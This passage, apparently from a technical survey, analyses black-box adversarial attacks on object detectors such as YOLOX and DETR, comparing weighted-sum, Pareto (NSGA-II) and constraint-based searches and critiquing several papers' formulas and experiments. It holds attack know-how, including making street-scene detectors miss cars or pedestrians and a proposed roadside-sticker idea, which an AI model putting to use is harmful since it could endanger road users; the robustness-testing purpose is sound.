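X makes the detector mislabel the real car. Y leaves the car correctly labelled and increases the detector's confidence about the bush, yet with equal weights Y has the lower, and therefore better, score. X would score better only if the weight on T were above 0.64 and the weight on F below 0.36. Equal weights are therefore a poor choice here for an attacker who mainly wants the car to disappear. The right weights vary from image to image because they depend on the class scores.

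Liang and colleagues compared different scores in one experiment on YOLOX and GFL, two one-stage detectors. They ran the attack with T alone, with F alone and with both, which is equivalent to using weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The combination lowered the mAP most. This supports using both objectives but gives little evidence about whether 0.5 is a good weight. They also describe the combined solution as closer to the Pareto front, although nobody has computed that front for these images.

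### How GARSDC spends its queries

A genetic algorithm that started from random noise would make little progress, because it would have to choose so many pixel values with so few queries. GARSDC narrows the task in three ways.

The first population has two members, each produced by a white-box attack on a substitute detector. Liang and colleagues surveyed more than 40 detectors and found that over 80% extract image features with a ResNet, a type of network with shortcut connections between layers. Perturbations transferred well between detectors with similar feature extractors, so the first member comes from an attack on Faster R-CNN with a ResNet. The second comes from an attack on SSD with VGG16, a network without shortcut connections, to give crossover two different parents. Each attack runs for 20 steps because longer runs overfitted the substitute and transferred less well.

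The algorithm changes one random patch of the image at a time. Patches start at 5% of the image and halve in size after 20, 100, 400, 1,000 and 2,000 queries. The algorithm scores a patch by multiplying each box's contribution by its IoU with the patch, so nearby detections count most. It discards any patch that overlaps no predicted box.

The divide-and-conquer algorithm splits the patch into four parts and runs a small genetic search in each. In each search, the worse candidate copies features from the better one and then mutates. The algorithm then merges the pixel changes selected in each part, selects again from the merged set, and keeps the best result.

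Liang and colleagues back the last step with an approximation guarantee. Let OPT be the best achievable value of the objective, i the number of parts, and z the largest number of pixel changes that the search may select. The value found is then at least

(1 − e^(−γ₁)) × max(α / i, γ₂ / z) × OPT

The ratios α, γ₁ and γ₂ measure how closely the objective follows diminishing returns, where each extra change adds less as changes accumulate. If all three equal 1, the bound is about 32% of OPT for two parts and 16% for four.

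The guarantee assumes a monotone objective, one that never gets worse when the search adds a change to the set. Detectors probably violate this assumption, because their early layers respond strongly to differences between neighbouring pixels. Brightening one pixel can create a false edge that lowers a detection's confidence, and then brightening its neighbour by the same amount removes the edge. PRFA's reversed squares exploit this sensitivity to contrast. Non-maximum suppression causes a larger reversal. Once R has displaced Q, any later change that weakens R makes the detector find the car again.

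The number of steps is a second obstacle. The bound holds after an expected number of steps that grows as z² × |s| × (1 + log i), where |s| is the number of values in the subset. For five per cent of an image's two million values, |s| is 100,000. Even with z = 10, the expression then exceeds ten million, far above 4,000 queries, although the formula leaves out a constant factor. The guarantee also applies to the weighted score, so even if its assumptions held, it would not show that the attack comes near the rest of the Pareto front. Experiments are needed to determine whether GARSDC works.

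### How much the second objective contributes

The experiments followed PRFA's set-up, with MS-COCO validation images, at most 4,000 queries per image and the L-infinity limit of 0.05. The mAP under each attack was as follows:

| Detector | Clean images | Square Attack | PRFA | GARSDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATSS | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| GFL | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| CenterNet | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
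| DetectoRS | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| FCOS | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| YOLOX | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

GARSDC lowered mAP the most on all six detectors. Liang and colleagues report that, on average, it lowered mAP by 12 points more than PRFA and used 980 fewer queries per image. The claim in their abstract that it reduces queries "by about 1000 times" therefore refers to a difference, not a ratio. The mAP advantage came mainly from small and medium-sized objects. On YOLOX, for instance, mAP for large objects was still 0.42 under GARSDC, compared with 0.51 under PRFA.

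These figures do not isolate the effect of the second objective, because GARSDC started from perturbations made on other models and PRFA did not. Liang and colleagues suggest that ATSS fell to 0.04 because the perturbation from the ResNet-based substitute transferred particularly well to it. The smaller lead on YOLOX, which has its own feature extractor design, fits this explanation. FCOS fits it less well, since its feature extractor belongs to the ResNet family and GARSDC's lead there was also only 8 points.

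An ablation study, which adds the components one at a time, separates some of these effects:

| Attack | mAP on GFL | mAP on YOLOX |
|---|---|---|
| PRFA | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| PRFA with T and F as its score | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| PRFA with a start from one other model | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Genetic algorithm on the whole image, same start | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| … with random subsets | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| … and divide and conquer | 0.18 | 0.31 |
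| … and a start from two models (full GARSDC) | 0.16 | 0.23 |

With the search unchanged, the new score improved the attack by only 3 to 4 points, but it added almost no work for the attacker. This is the best evidence here that a second objective helps even in a simple sum. The transferred start gained 10 points on GFL. On YOLOX it gained nothing by itself, but mAP fell by 8 points in the last step, where the population came from two different models. Having a second, dissimilar parent seems to matter more on YOLOX than the quality of either parent.

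The choice of search had an even larger effect. From the same starting point, the genetic algorithm on the whole image left YOLOX at 0.42, 11 points worse than PRFA, and using random subsets lowered that to 0.29. Divide and conquer, the component with the theoretical guarantee, gained 2 points on GFL and lost 2 on YOLOX.

The ablation tests the second objective only within PRFA, so its effect in the full GARSDC could be larger or smaller than 3 to 4 points. Differences of 2 or 3 points on a small set of images may also be partly chance, and the table gives no measure of spread to check this.

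### Several objects in one total

A street scene may contain a dozen objects, and a single score has to combine them even if the attacker only wants to make them vanish. *EvoAttack* (Chan and Cheng, 2022) adds up the confidence scores of all detected objects. Its genetic algorithm stops when no object remains above the paper's detection threshold of 0.7. A later journal version, *Evoattack* (Chan and Cheng, 2025), extends the attack from RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN to YOLOv5 and from road scenes to images for aerial vehicles.

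A plain sum of confidences can rank the wrong candidate first. If one perturbation hides the first of two cars and leaves the second at 0.95, the total is 0.95. Another that lowers both cars to 0.72 has a worse total of 1.44, although each car is only 0.02 from the threshold and the car left by the first perturbation may be very hard to hide. MohajerAnsari and colleagues use a reward based on the highest confidence for a class anywhere in the image, so if there are two bottles at 0.9 and 0.8, hiding the weaker one does not increase the reward.

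*ColorFD* scores each object separately, using the highest confidence among boxes that have the right class and an IoU of at least 0.3 with the object. A replacement box can therefore keep the score high, and shifting a box sideways doesn't by itself lower the score if the IoU stays at or above 0.3. In the example with P, Q and R, suppressing P lowers the car's score only from 0.92 to 0.88, because Q takes over. When R displaces Q, the score is 0.90, since R's IoU of 0.38 still qualifies.

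The separate scores also affect which candidates survive. Differential evolution normally compares a child with its parent on the total alone. Suppose two aircraft score 0.9 and 0.4 with the parent's patches, a total of 1.3, and 0.5 and 0.9 with the child's, a total of 1.4. This comparison would discard the child and lose its progress on the first aircraft. *ColorFD* copies the child's patches for the first aircraft into the parent and queries the detector again. If the copied patches have the same effect there, the scores are 0.5 and 0.4, and the search keeps the new candidate because the total has not risen.

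Such an exchange is possible because each aircraft has its own four coloured patches. Noise spread over a whole image is harder to divide among the objects. Each exchange also takes an extra query, so a single child can require many queries when there are many objects. *ColorFD* does not test the attack without this rule, so the rule's contribution to the attack's success is unknown.

### Adding the size of the perturbation to the score

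GARSDC and PRFA cap the size of the perturbation and put only damage in the score. The original EvoAttack has no size objective either, but it limits noise through its mutation schedule. Chan and Cheng give the example of an object that fills a 160-by-200-pixel box. Mutating 1% of the box in every generation changes 320 pixels each time, which after 100 generations adds up to as many changes as the box has pixels. Their schedule instead changes one pixel per object for the first 15 generations, two for the next 15, and so on. It switches to 320 pixels and upwards only after generation 750.

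In attacks on RetinaNet using 30 MS-COCO images, the schedule reduced the number of changed pixels by 31% and the L2 size by 21% on average, compared with a constant mutation rate. For images where the attack succeeded before the switch, the reductions were 82% and 65%. The schedule adds less noise when an image is easy to attack, but it never compares the sizes of two successful perturbations.

TM-EVO, the attack by McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues, builds on EvoAttack and puts size into the score:

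score = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + w₃M₃

- M₁ is the average confidence of the original objects.
- M₂ is the number of changed pixels divided by the number of pixels inside the original boxes.
- M₃ is the L2 size of the perturbation divided by the L2 distance from the original image to an all-black or all-white one, whichever is further away.

The divisions put all three objectives on roughly the same scale. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ start at 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, which strongly favours small perturbations. If the best score does not improve for ten generations, the algorithm raises w₁ by 5% and lowers w₂ and w₃ by 5%.

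Suppose the objects have an average confidence of 0.95, and the only way to hide them all is a perturbation with M₂ = 0.10 and M₃ = 0.05. At the starting weights, the unchanged image scores 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, which is better (lower) than the successful attack's 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135. If each plateau multiplies the weight on confidence by 1.05 and the weight on M₂ and M₃ by 0.95, the attack first scores better after the fourth plateau, at 0.110 against 0.115. The search begins near the unchanged image and accepts more noise only when it can make no progress with less. The attacker therefore does not have to guess how to weigh noise against damage for each image.

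However, the final weights reflect how often the search got stuck, not how much the attacker minds visible noise. The run also stops at the first image in which no object has a confidence above 0.9, so it reports only one of the trade-offs it passes through. An object at 0.89 counts as hidden, although a system with a threshold of 0.5 would still detect it.

TM-EVO also removes noise after each mutation. It restores each changed pixel to its original value with a probability that starts at 0.3, and keeps the cleaner image only if M₁ is unchanged and both M₂ and M₃ have fallen. The cleaner image then Pareto-dominates the noisier one on the three metrics, so this step needs no weights, although the attack otherwise relies on a weighted sum. M₂ and M₃ can be computed from the image alone, but checking M₁ requires a query.

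McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues compared TM-EVO with EvoAttack on five images from MS-COCO and five from KITTI. They ran each attack five times per image on both DETR and Faster R-CNN, for 100 runs per attack, and every run succeeded. TM-EVO's 60.8% reduction in changed pixels was statistically significant at the 95% level, but repeated runs on ten images are weak evidence about images in general.

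The L2 size fell only on Faster R-CNN. On DETR it was about the same as EvoAttack's for MS-COCO and larger for KITTI, so the attack sometimes made stronger changes to fewer pixels. Average run times were similar overall. On Faster R-CNN, TM-EVO was 112 seconds faster for MS-COCO and 112 seconds slower for KITTI.

How much of the drop in changed pixels comes from the weighted score is unclear, because TM-EVO adds the size metrics, shifting weights and noise removal together, and no experiment separates their effects. Noise removal alone could account for much of the drop, since every image it accepts has fewer changed pixels than before. McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues compare TM-EVO only with EvoAttack and leave a comparison with multi-objective search to future work. Chan and Cheng list multi-objective genetic algorithms such as NSGA-II among possible improvements to EvoAttack.

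## Searching for the whole Pareto set with NSGA-II

A weighted search returns one perturbation per image, and the weights largely decide which one. A tester who sees only that result can't tell whether a slightly smaller perturbation would have done nearly as much damage or none at all. A search for the whole Pareto set returns perturbations of many sizes, so the tester can see how much damage is done at each size.

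In the example with perturbations A to E, going from A to B adds 2 units of L2 size and lowers the remaining overlap by only 0.1. The next 2 units, from B to C, lower it by 0.5, and the last 3, from C to E, by 0.3. The detector withstands small changes well, then fails quickly as they get larger. A weighted search with w = 0.12 would return only C, so the tester would learn that a change of size 4 leaves an overlap of 0.4, but not that halving the size almost restores the original output.

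Srinivas and Deb (1994), who developed the predecessor of NSGA-II, objected that the result of a weighted search depends largely on the weights, and that a solution suited to one designer may not suit another. An attacker can repeat the search with other weights, but *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) points out that each run only "hopefully" finds a different solution. In the example, runs with w = 0.11 and w = 0.14 both return C.

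Dominance also doesn't depend on how each objective is scaled. If the attacker measures perturbation size in different units, or squares the L2 norm, the candidates keep the same order on that objective, so every dominance relation stays the same. With a weighted sum, either change can change which candidate ranks best.

### How NSGA-II chooses survivors

NSGA-II, which Deb and colleagues introduced, produces new candidates by crossover and mutation, much as GenAttack does. But it compares candidates by Pareto rank and crowding distance rather than by a single fitness value.

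Candidates that no other candidate dominates have rank 1. The algorithm sets them aside, finds the undominated candidates among the rest, gives those rank 2, and continues until every candidate has a rank. Suppose we add a sixth perturbation, F, with size 8 and overlap 0.7, to the example. A, B, C and E have rank 1. D has rank 2, because only C dominates it. F has rank 3, because D still dominates it after the algorithm sets aside the rank-1 candidates.

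NSGA-II uses crowding distance to choose between candidates of equal rank. For each objective, the algorithm sorts the candidates of one rank, measures the gap between each candidate's two neighbours, and divides the gap by the objective's range. It then adds up each candidate's results across all objectives. The candidates with the lowest and highest values for any objective receive an infinite distance, so the search keeps them.

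| Perturbation | Gap in size | Gap in overlap | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | end point | end point | infinite |
| B | (4 − 0) / 7 = 0.57 | (1.0 − 0.4) / 0.9 = 0.67 | 1.24 |
| C | (7 − 2) / 7 = 0.71 | (0.9 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.89 | 1.60 |
| E | end point | end point | infinite |

NSGA-II selects C over B because C has more empty space around it. C is also the better compromise, but crowding distance does not measure that. If the population contained another rank-1 candidate near C, with size 4.2 and overlap 0.38, C's distance would fall to 0.89 and the algorithm would select B instead.

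With a population of N candidates, one generation runs as follows:

1. Draw two candidates at random and keep the one with the lower rank or, if the ranks are equal, the larger crowding distance. Repeat until there are enough parents.
2. Make N children from the parents by crossover and mutation.
3. Query the detector with each child and compute its objectives.
4. Merge the old population with the children and rank all 2N candidates.
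5. Fill the N places of the next population rank by rank. If a rank has more candidates than there are places left, take those with the largest crowding distances.

Suppose N is 3, the old population is A, D and F, and the children are B, C and E. Rank 1 contains A, B, C and E, but only three can be kept. A and E are kept because their crowding distances are infinite, and C takes the last place. B drops out because the population is too small to hold the whole front. The fact that a weighted sum cannot find B plays no part in this.

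Parents compete with their children in step 4, so a good perturbation is not discarded just because a generation ends. Deb and colleagues added this feature, called elitism, after criticism that the original algorithm could lose good solutions. They also made the ranking faster. It now takes on the order of 120,000 comparisons of two numbers for 202 candidates and three objectives, which is negligible compared with running a detector on 101 images.

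In step 5, the algorithm calculates the distances once and then removes all surplus candidates together, so it can discard two near-identical perturbations and leave a gap that either one would have filled. *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (Zheng and Doerr, 2022) describes a later variant that removes one candidate at a time and updates its neighbours' distances after each removal.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), which studies how vision models respond to altered images, ranks 50 candidates per round by dominance. In its adversarial attacks, it puts candidates of equal rank in random order instead of sorting them by crowding distance. The stated aim is to keep the search from settling too early on one type of attack.

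The rest of a search may also need to change, because many methods assume a single best candidate. For instance, the formula for new candidates in *ColorFD* includes a term that moves them towards the current best one. A Pareto search has no single best candidate, since A, B, C and E all have the same rank.

### Early Pareto searches against classifiers

Suzuki and colleagues describe their attack on classifiers as the first to keep its objectives separate instead of adding them up. They name NSGA-II as a suitable algorithm but use MOEA/D in all their experiments. MOEA/D splits the problem into many single-objective searches, each with different weights on the objectives, and runs them at the same time. Each search builds new candidates using solutions from searches with similar weights.

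MOEA/D has weights and can still find points like B, because the version that Suzuki and colleagues use does not add the objectives. It takes the best value seen so far on each objective, here a size of 0 and an overlap of 0.1, and scores a candidate by its worst weighted shortfall:

score = max(λ₁ × size, λ₂ × (overlap − 0.1))

With λ₁ = 0.25 and λ₂ = 0.75, B scores 0.60, A 0.68, C 1.00, D 1.25 and E 1.75. The search selects B because it has the lowest score.

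In Suzuki and colleagues' experiment on changed pixels, the results ranged from 15 pixels to more than 400. This range is not due to the algorithm alone, because the first population already contained very different kinds of perturbation. They divided its 500 candidates into eight groups. Candidates in one group could change at most 0.5% of the pixels, by up to 200 brightness levels, while those in another could change up to 95% of them, by at most 16 levels. Starting with such varied candidates is a sensible way to cover a front.

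Large images are also a problem, because a mask with one value per pixel has too many values to search well. Suzuki and colleagues tried two smaller encodings on a 224 by 224 pixel photograph of a cat. The first changed brightness in blocks of 3 by 3 pixels, which took 5,625 values. The second changed the strengths of wave-like patterns within blocks, which took between 848 and 1,424. Both fooled the classifier, and the noise was less conspicuous in the most flexible of the wave versions, though one photograph isn't enough to tell which encoding is better. The number of values matters even more for detectors, because they usually take larger images.

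Baia and colleagues used NSGA-II's ranking and crowding distance in an attack that looks for one sequence of photo filters that works on many images. An outer genetic algorithm chooses the filters and an inner search sets their strengths. The two objectives are the share of images that the classifier still gets right and the share that a defence flags. They tuned the filters on 200 images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and tested them on the other 9,800. With a genetic algorithm as the inner search, the filters fooled the classifier on 63.8% of the test images, and the defence flagged 3.4% of those successes.

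Baia and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks succeed on more than 90% of images, but the defence had detected 84.5% of the images altered by earlier attacks on CIFAR-10. An attack with 90% success and that detection rate would succeed undetected on only 14% of images, compared with about 62% for the filters. Success and avoiding detection may therefore not need a Pareto search. If being caught is as bad for the attacker as failing, the share of images that are both misclassified and unflagged is a natural single objective, whereas perturbation size and damage have no comparable common unit.

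Baia and colleagues' algorithm returns one "best" sequence of filters, so a reader can't see how many more detections would have come with a higher success rate. Even if it returned the whole front, the front would be coarse, because the outer population has only ten members.

In *Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2024) used the number of changed pixels as the second objective. They combined differential evolution with several selection rules and attacked five image classifiers, using 150 photographs from ImageNet. The NSGA-II version consistently changed fewer pixels than the others, although the single-objective version was the fastest. Because the single-objective version optimises only the classifier's error, the comparison with it shows the benefit of including the pixel count. It doesn't show whether a Pareto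 search is better than a weighted sum of the same two objectives.

Bartlett and colleagues also tried undoing changes at random after the search, keeping each reversal if the classifier was still wrong. This reduced the number of changed pixels and the amount of noise, which suggests the searches had stopped some way short of the true Pareto front.

Researchers still use both formulations. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) sets out a Pareto version that maximises the attack's strength and minimises its visibility, and a single-objective version with fixed limits on each pixel.

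### The butterfly-effect attack on detectors

Doan and colleagues brought NSGA-II to object detectors to answer a more specific question: can a small change in one part of an image disturb detections somewhere else? They chose the algorithm because they wanted varied solutions, which the crowding distance favours. They minimise the L2 size of the perturbation and the remaining overlap with same-class boxes, and maximise the distance of the change from the objects:

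distance = Σ (sᵢⱼ × Dᵢⱼ) / (a pixel count)

In the distance formula, sᵢⱼ is the largest of the three colour changes at pixel (i, j), and Dᵢⱼ is the distance from that pixel to the centre of the nearest original box. The sum runs over the whole image.

Each candidate is a mask with a whole number between −255 and 255 for every colour value. Crossover swaps pixels between two masks. Doan and colleagues tried four kinds of mutation: replacing a pixel's values with their complements, shuffling pixels, giving them random values, and flipping them horizontally or vertically.

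The experiments used street scenes from KITTI. Doan and colleagues attacked 25 YOLOv5 models and 25 DETR models on 16 images each, to compare a convolutional detector with a transformer. Every search had a population of 101 and ran for 100 iterations, or roughly 10,000 queries per image and model. The masks could change only the right half of the image. (The missed bicycles that illustrate the effect at the start of the paper show the reverse arrangement, with noise on the left and errors on the right.)

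Restricting the changes to the right half of the image makes the effect easy to see, because if a box on the left moves or disappears, the cause must lie on the right, whatever score the distance objective gives the mask. But a car just left of the middle may still be only a few pixels from the nearest change.

The noise is restricted to the right half of the image, but the overlap objective, as Doan and colleagues define it, averages over all the original boxes, including any on the right. A perturbation can therefore score well by covering a pedestrian on the right with noise, without changing any box on the left. A low overlap is evidence of a butterfly effect only if boxes on the left have changed.

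### Errors on the untouched half

A prediction on the untouched half can change in five ways, and the overlap objective scores them differently. Suppose the detector originally found a single car, in a box of 100 by 100 pixels:

| Change | Example | Remaining overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The object vanishes | no box | 0 |
| The label changes | "car" becomes "truck" | 0 |
| The box changes size | the width halves | 0.5 |
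| The box moves | 20 pixels sideways | 0.67 |
| A new object appears | a second "car" on an empty road | 1.0 |

In the experiments, some masks made the detector report objects that weren't there. This was a side effect, since the overlap covers only the original boxes and doesn't reward new ones, and these masks survived for other reasons.

A mask that only makes the detector report an object that isn't there is unlikely to stay in the population. Its overlap is 1.0, the same as the unchanged image's, and its size is larger, so the unchanged image dominates it on those two objectives. Only its distance score can keep it in the population. The number of these false detections in the results is therefore weak evidence of how easily an attacker could cause them on purpose.

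A small change to the objective would fix this. The search could also find the best match for each new box among the original boxes and average those values. In the last row of the table, the real car would count as 1 and the invented one as 0, and the average of 0.5 would distinguish the mask from a harmless one.

The formula can also understate a loss, because one new box can match several original boxes. If the boxes of two parked cars overlap with an IoU of 0.3 and the detector loses one of the cars, the surviving box still counts as a 0.3 match for the lost car. The average for the pair is then 0.65 instead of 0.5. This could matter in street scenes, where parked cars often overlap.

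Finally, Doan and colleagues assume that the detector's output on the original image is correct. If the detector had mistaken a bush for a pedestrian and the noise removed that error, the overlap would fall and the search would count the improvement as damage. If the noise revealed a cyclist that the detector had missed, the overlap would not change. The objective measures how much the output changes, which equals loss of accuracy only when the original output was right.

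### Errors in the distance formula

The distance formula divides by a quantity that Doan and colleagues call the number of unperturbed pixels, but the formula as written counts the pixels that *have* changed. An invented pair of perturbations in an image of 100 by 100 pixels shows which count favours strong, distant changes, as Doan and colleagues intend:

| | Many faint changes nearby | Few strong changes far away |
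|---|---|---|
| Changed pixels | 1,000 | 10 |
| Strength of each change | 5 | 100 |
| Distance from the object | 20 | 100 |
| Weighted sum | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Divided by changed pixels | 100 | 10,000 |
| Divided by unchanged pixels | 11.1 | 10.0 |

Dividing by the changed pixels strongly favours the distant perturbation, as intended, whereas dividing by the unchanged pixels slightly favours the nearby one, so the formula is probably right and its label wrong.

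However, the distance formula as written is undefined for the unchanged image, which is in the first population. No pixels have changed, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. The program must assign this image a distance separately, and that value affects which candidates the image dominates.

Dividing by the changed pixels also turns the objective into an average, so no mask can score higher than its best pixel would alone. Changing one pixel at full strength, in the corner furthest from every object, would score at least as high as any other mask, though it would probably not harm any detection. Adding a weaker or nearer change lowers the score, even if that change makes the attack work. The end of the front with the best distance scores is therefore likely to contain perturbations that are useless as attacks, much as the end with the smallest perturbations contains the unchanged image.

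The algorithm has a sign error for pixels inside the boxes. According to the text, these pixels get a negative value, so that noise on an object lowers the score. But the algorithm negates the average distance over the image twice, which leaves it positive. Suppose the average is 40 and a pixel just outside the margin around a box lies 25 pixels from the box's centre. A change at that pixel would be multiplied by 25, and an equal change on the object by 40. Followed literally, the formula would favour moving noise from the edge of an object onto the object.

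Doan and colleagues' program may well follow the text rather than the printed formula. If it followed the formula, the error would not undermine a change seen on the untouched half. It would matter for objects on the right half, because the search could cover them with noise and still get a good distance score.

Even with the correct sign, measuring from the centre of the box treats large and small objects differently. A change 10 pixels outside the edge of a truck 200 pixels wide is 110 pixels from the truck's centre, while the same gap beside a pedestrian 30 pixels wide gives a distance of 25. The same distance score can therefore mean that the noise is almost touching one object but well away from another. Distance to the nearest edge would better measure how unrelated the noise is to the object.

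### The trouble with a third objective

NSGA-II works best with two objectives. On a two-objective front, sorting the masks by size also sorts them by overlap, in reverse, so each mask has the same neighbours on both. When distance is added as a third objective, a mask's neighbours in size may be quite different masks from its neighbours in distance, but NSGA-II still adds up the gaps as if the neighbours were the same on every objective.

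Zheng and Doerr illustrate the problem with five points and four objectives. Two points, (99, 101, 0, 200) and (101, 99, 0, 200), lie close together, as do (0, 200, 99, 101) and (0, 200, 101, 99). The fifth point, (100, 100, 100, 100), is far from all of them, so a good measure of isolation would rank it first. On the first objective, however, its neighbours have the values 99 and 101, a gap of 2 in a range of 101. The gap and range are the same on the other three objectives, so its crowding distance is 8/101, or about 0.08. Every other point scores at least 3.9, so NSGA-II would discard the isolated point first.

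They then prove that this does lasting harm on a simple benchmark in which the candidates are strings of zeros and ones and every string is Pareto-optimal. With three or more objectives, NSGA-II misses a constant fraction of the front for a time that grows exponentially with the problem's size, even with a large population. With two objectives, it finds the whole front quickly. Zheng and Doerr think many other problems, including continuous ones, very likely cause the same difficulty.

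Nobody has shown how much this problem affects the butterfly-effect search. The proof is about covering the whole front, which a search with 101 candidates and 100 iterations could not do on a street scene anyway. A shortage of candidates may be the more immediate limit. With two objectives the front is a curve, which 101 points could divide into 100 short steps, but with three it is generally a surface, on which the same points would form a grid of only about ten by ten. The crowding distance is meant to spread those points evenly, but it becomes unreliable with three objectives.

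One remedy is NSGA-III, which replaces the crowding distance with a set of reference points spread over the objectives. *A Mathematical Runtime Analysis of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm III (NSGA-III)* (2022) notes that NSGA-III's developers found it suitable for benchmarks with 3 to 15 objectives. *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024) keeps NSGA-II and changes only the crowding distance, so that a point far from all others always receives a large value. It proves guarantees like those for NSGA-III on several benchmarks and reports no disadvantage with two objectives. Repeating the butterfly-effect experiments with this distance would need few other changes.

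### The missing middle of the front

Doan and colleagues plot only three solutions from each run, the best one on each objective. In the five-point example, which has two objectives, this rule would show only A, which makes no change and does no harm, and E, a change of size 7 that nearly destroys the output. It would omit C, which does two-thirds of the damage at little more than half the size.

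The solution with the smallest perturbation may be even less informative. The unchanged image has a perturbation of zero, so no other solution can dominate it and its crowding distance is infinite. It should therefore survive to the last iteration and be the one plotted as best on size in every run, unless Doan and colleagues left it out.

The solution with the lowest overlap is the most informative of the three because it shows how much damage the search managed to do. But its size and distance are not fixed, so two detectors could both lose every box in their most damaging solutions even though one of them had already failed at a fifth of the size. The reason to run a Pareto search is to reveal such differences. The searches may well have found them, since the final population holds up to 101 candidates per run, but the plots do not show them.

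A plot of remaining overlap against size for all the rank-1 candidates, with colour showing distance, would fill the gap. Averaging such curves over 16 images takes some care because the images have different numbers of objects, and so the curves have different steps. A simple alternative is to fix a few sizes and report the lowest overlap found at or below each.

### Several detectors, video and stickers

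The attack extends easily to an ensemble, a group of detectors whose outputs a system combines for safety. NSGA-II runs as before, with the overlap and distance averaged over the detectors, but evaluating each candidate takes one query per detector.

Averaging keeps the number of objectives at three. With a separate overlap objective for each of 25 models, the search would have 27 objectives, and hardly any mask would dominate another. Selection would then depend almost entirely on crowding distance, which works worst when there are many objectives. Instead of averaging, an attacker could minimise the highest overlap on any detector, which needs only one overlap objective and identifies the most resistant model. Doan and colleagues give formulas for the averages but report no results for ensembles, so it is still unclear how often one mask can disturb several detectors at once.

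They also propose searching for a mask that works on successive frames of a video, and adding a fourth objective based on the detector's internal features, which would require grey-box access.

Their most practical suggestion is that, if noise on one side of an image can disturb detections on the other, someone might hide a moving vehicle from a detector by putting stickers on fixed roadside objects. The experiments did not test this. The search sets every pixel's colour exactly, whereas a camera would see a sticker in changing light, at a different size and angle in each frame, and only in colours a printer can reproduce. A mask that depends on exact pixel values may lose its effect under these conditions. Testing the idea would require searching for patterns that still work after such changes, then printing them and filming them from a moving car.

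## Fixing or ranking objectives instead of trading them off

A tester who wants to know whether a detector can miss a pedestrian must first make the pedestrian disappear from the output. The size of the perturbation matters only after that. A Pareto search doesn't use this priority, so it uses some of its queries on perturbations too small to hide anyone. A weighted sum can even rank a failed attack above a successful one, as TM-EVO's starting weights sometimes do.

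The constraint method and the priority order both let the tester put the main aim first.

### Setting a cap and moving it

The constraint method minimises one objective and puts a cap on each of the others:

minimise f₁(δ) over all δ in Δ, subject to f₂(δ) ≤ c₂, …, fₘ(δ) ≤ cₘ

In the example with perturbations A to E, the attacker can cap the L2 size and minimise the overlap, or cap the overlap and minimise the size:

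| Result | Cap on size, lowest overlap wins | Cap on overlap, smallest size wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to just under 2 | 1.0 |
| B | 2 to just under 4 | 0.9 to just under 1.0 |
| C | 4 to just under 7 | 0.4 to just under 0.9 |
| E | 7 or more | 0.1 to just under 0.4 |

Moving either cap through its range returns the whole front, including B. A weighted sum misses B because it always compares B with all of A, C and E, whereas a size cap of 3 removes C and E first. *Identifying the Preferred Subset of Enzymatic Profiles in Nonlinear Kinetic Metabolic Models* studies cell metabolism, where the front can have dents, and uses the constraint method for this reason.

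The same study describes how to choose the caps by minimising each objective separately, noting the best and worst values, and dividing the range between them into equal intervals. Here the two separate searches return A and E, so the size runs from 0 to 7. Four equal intervals give caps of 0, 1.75, 3.5, 5.25 and 7, which return A, A, B, C and E. One of the five searches is redundant because it returns A again, and because detectors have stepped fronts, many caps may fall on the same step. Emmerich and Deutz warn that a suitable range is hard to choose without knowing where the front lies.

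They also note that the method can return weakly Pareto-optimal points, such as the perturbation with size 3 and overlap 0.9. With a size cap of 3, this perturbation ties with B on overlap, so the search may return either. Choosing the smaller perturbation when there is a tie fixes this.

An attacker can reuse results between searches with different caps. A perturbation that meets a cap of 3 also meets a cap of 5, so the search with a cap of 5 can start from the perturbation found with a cap of 3.

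In a black-box attack, a cap on size is much easier to enforce than a cap on overlap. The attacker can measure a perturbation's size without querying the detector and trim it if it exceeds the cap, as Square Attack does. Checking the overlap takes a query, and most random candidates will exceed the cap. A search with a cap on overlap therefore works best if it starts from a perturbation that already succeeds and then shrinks it, as the Boundary Attack does against classifiers.

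### Success first, then size

A strict priority order uses the second objective only to break ties. This is rarely useful when the first objective can take any value in a range, because exact ties almost never happen. If overlap comes first, a perturbation with an overlap of 0.099 and a size of 50 beats E, which has an overlap of 0.1 and a size of 7. The second objective matters only if the first has few possible values, such as success or failure of the attack.

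Williams and Li (2023), in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, built an attack on classifiers around this idea. They replaced the usual definition of dominance with three rules:

- A perturbation that fools the classifier dominates one that doesn't.
- If both fool it, the one with the smaller L2 norm dominates.
- If neither does, the one with the lower loss dominates. The loss measures how far the classifier is from the error that the attacker wants.

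Suppose an attack in the five-point example succeeds when the overlap is at most 0.5, and the overlap also serves as the loss. The order from best to worst is then C, E, D, B, A. The unchanged image, A, comes last, although ordinary dominance gives it rank 1. D ranks above B even though it is more than twice as large, because size doesn't affect the ranking until an attack succeeds.

The modified rules put all candidates in a single ranking, apart from exact ties, so there are no trade-offs left to map, although Williams and Li describe their method as a search for a set of trade-offs. The top-ranked candidate is the same as with an overlap cap of 0.5. The rules improve on a plain cap by also ranking the failures, which gives the search a direction before it has found any success.

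### How two measures of size become one

Williams and Li started with three objectives: the loss, the L2 norm and the number of changed pixels (L0). They reduced these to two by allowing each colour value to change only by −1, 0 or 1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

Each changed colour value then adds exactly 1 to the squared L2 norm. A changed pixel has between one and three changed colour values, so

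L0 ≤ L2² ≤ 3 × L0

When values are restricted, L0 must approach zero as L2 does. Otherwise, an attacker can make L2 tiny while still changing every pixel very slightly.

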